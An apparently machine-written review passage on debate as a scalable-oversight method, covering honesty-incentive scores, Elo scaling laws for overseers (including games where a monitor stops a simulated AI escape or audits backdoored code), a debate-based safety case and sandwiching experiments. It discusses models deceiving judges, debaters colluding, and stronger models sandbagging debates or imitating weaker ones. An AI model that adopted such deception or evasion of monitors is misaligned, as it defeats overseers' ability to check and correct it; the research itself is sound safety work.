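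Suppose a lay judge gives paracetamol a probability of 0.8 when the agent argues for it, and gives ibuprofen 0.6 when the agent argues for ibuprofen. The difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29, so the agent gains only a little by being honest. If a critic's objections reduced the second probability to 0.2 and left the first unchanged, the difference would rise to about 1.39. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.

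Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format, compared with 1.24 when the judge worked alone and 1.23 when it read one argument from one side. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, scored no more than 0.37. It therefore seems to have made lying much more rewarding, while debate scored only modestly higher than the judge alone.

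In debates, more persuasive agents also had more to gain from honesty. That is encouraging, but the researchers had to tell models to argue for false answers, and a model that lies on instruction may not lie as well as one with its own reasons. The score is also an average, so it could hide a protocol that rewards honesty on 99 questions and a disastrous lie on the hundredth. The researchers therefore suggest studying the worst cases too. The test also still requires someone who knows which answer is true.

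### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between an overseer and its opponent. They had language models play four games against each other and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is *g* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer should win with probability

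1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Each model had separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. They fitted lines that predict skill in each game from general ability.

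| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success when 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate is barely better than a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time, even though it looks by far the best. More hopefully, stronger debaters were generally no better at misleading judges, while stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. This fits Wang's finding that a judge's own ability matters a great deal.

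These percentages already assume the best use of intermediate overseers. A trusted model might oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and adding steps helps only in games that favour the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game when both players are equally able, and each player's skill at it rises one point for each point of general ability. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger would work 50% of the time in one step. With a model halfway between, each step would work 76% of the time and both together 58%. Without the initial advantage, adding the halfway model would lower success from 9% to 6%.

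The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. The debate results come from only 20 questions per set, and the models are now very old. Engels and colleagues also warn that they prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, and that real debaters might cooperate against the judge. The models acted out the escape in a story, which is different from carrying one out. The framework is useful for asking how fast oversight weakens as the gap grows, but 51.7% is not a reliable forecast for debates between future systems.

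### A safety case built on debate

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would eventually have to argue that a particular system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, supported by evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly more capable than people. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The argument has four parts:

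1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from growing.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim involves human judges. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process. This process explores every argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about each one. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, and that the process is usually right.

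The process can only be as good as its judges. Random errors should cancel out over a long training run, so the sketch requires a limit on systematic errors, both by people and by the model that imitates them. To assess the people, Buhl and colleagues propose holding trial debates, comparing judgments with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and checking for known biases in other subjects. They acknowledge that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that there may be unknown biases, and that it is unclear how much error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and say the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

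*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to justify a system after building it. On that view, a developer should measure judges' errors from the first training debates onwards.

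### Evidence about judges that experts can't provide

The assumption about human input covers only the questions that reach a judge, so it is less demanding than it first seems. A doctor who couldn't assess a whole treatment plan might still be able to tell whether one study used a suitable control group. A developer could take 200 such questions from debates between the strongest available systems, have three specialists each spend an eight-hour day on every question, and compare their conclusions with the judges' ordinary verdicts. This would take 4,800 hours and cost about $530,000 at Mercor's average rate.

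That would measure the errors caused by haste or lack of training, on the questions debaters choose, but it wouldn't reveal errors that the specialists share. To find those, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as later trial results, planted flaws and machine-checked answers. Training debaters to exploit human judges in mathematics, with a proof checker as the reference overseer, would show how easily debaters can find the judges' weaknesses in that field.

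Zhang and colleagues' guarantees depend on two error rates that must be estimated for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers can estimate both by planting flaws, but the estimates apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A new adversary may find other kinds, so developers would have to keep measuring as the debaters improve.

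### Does success in a sandwich predict success above it?

Michael and Cotra expected methods that work below expert level to keep working just above it. Researchers could strengthen the case for this by repeating an experiment with increasingly able judges and debaters and showing that the benefit doesn't shrink. If the benefit held steady across ten levels of ability, it would be surprising if it vanished at the eleventh.

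*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect stronger models to behave differently from current ones. Current models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Stronger models may rely on concepts that no human has, and they may be able to lose debates on purpose. The safety case sketch has to rule out a debater that avoids a winning counterargument so that training won't reinforce that argument, but Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to do this. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, no test based on behaviour alone can detect a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. A sandwiching experiment with a model too weak to do any of these things doesn't test whether the protocol can handle them.

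The Codenames researchers argue that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to carry over to real use should explain which of the overseer's weaknesses the method compensates for, and why it would compensate for the same weakness there. In their example, a person overseeing an AI that drafts legislation has to read the draft, predict its effects and decide whether those effects meet the stated goals. If AI assistants can be trusted with the first two tasks, success depends only on how often the person gets the third one wrong.

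By this standard, some results should hold up better than others as models get stronger. A verified quote saves the judge reading time no matter how capable the debater who found it, so that benefit probably extends to stronger systems. There is no comparable reason to expect debate to teach the judge a missing concept, because the debaters decide what to explain and the judge may not notice what both of them left out.

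Failure in a sandwiching experiment is therefore stronger evidence than success. A protocol that can't handle a small gap between overseer and model, even on questions with known answers, shouldn't be trusted with a large gap where the answers are unknown. Success might justify a small step, such as using a slightly superhuman research agent in an offline data centre where serious harm would take many errors. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails where a few errors could be catastrophic, because retraining the system afterwards would come too late.
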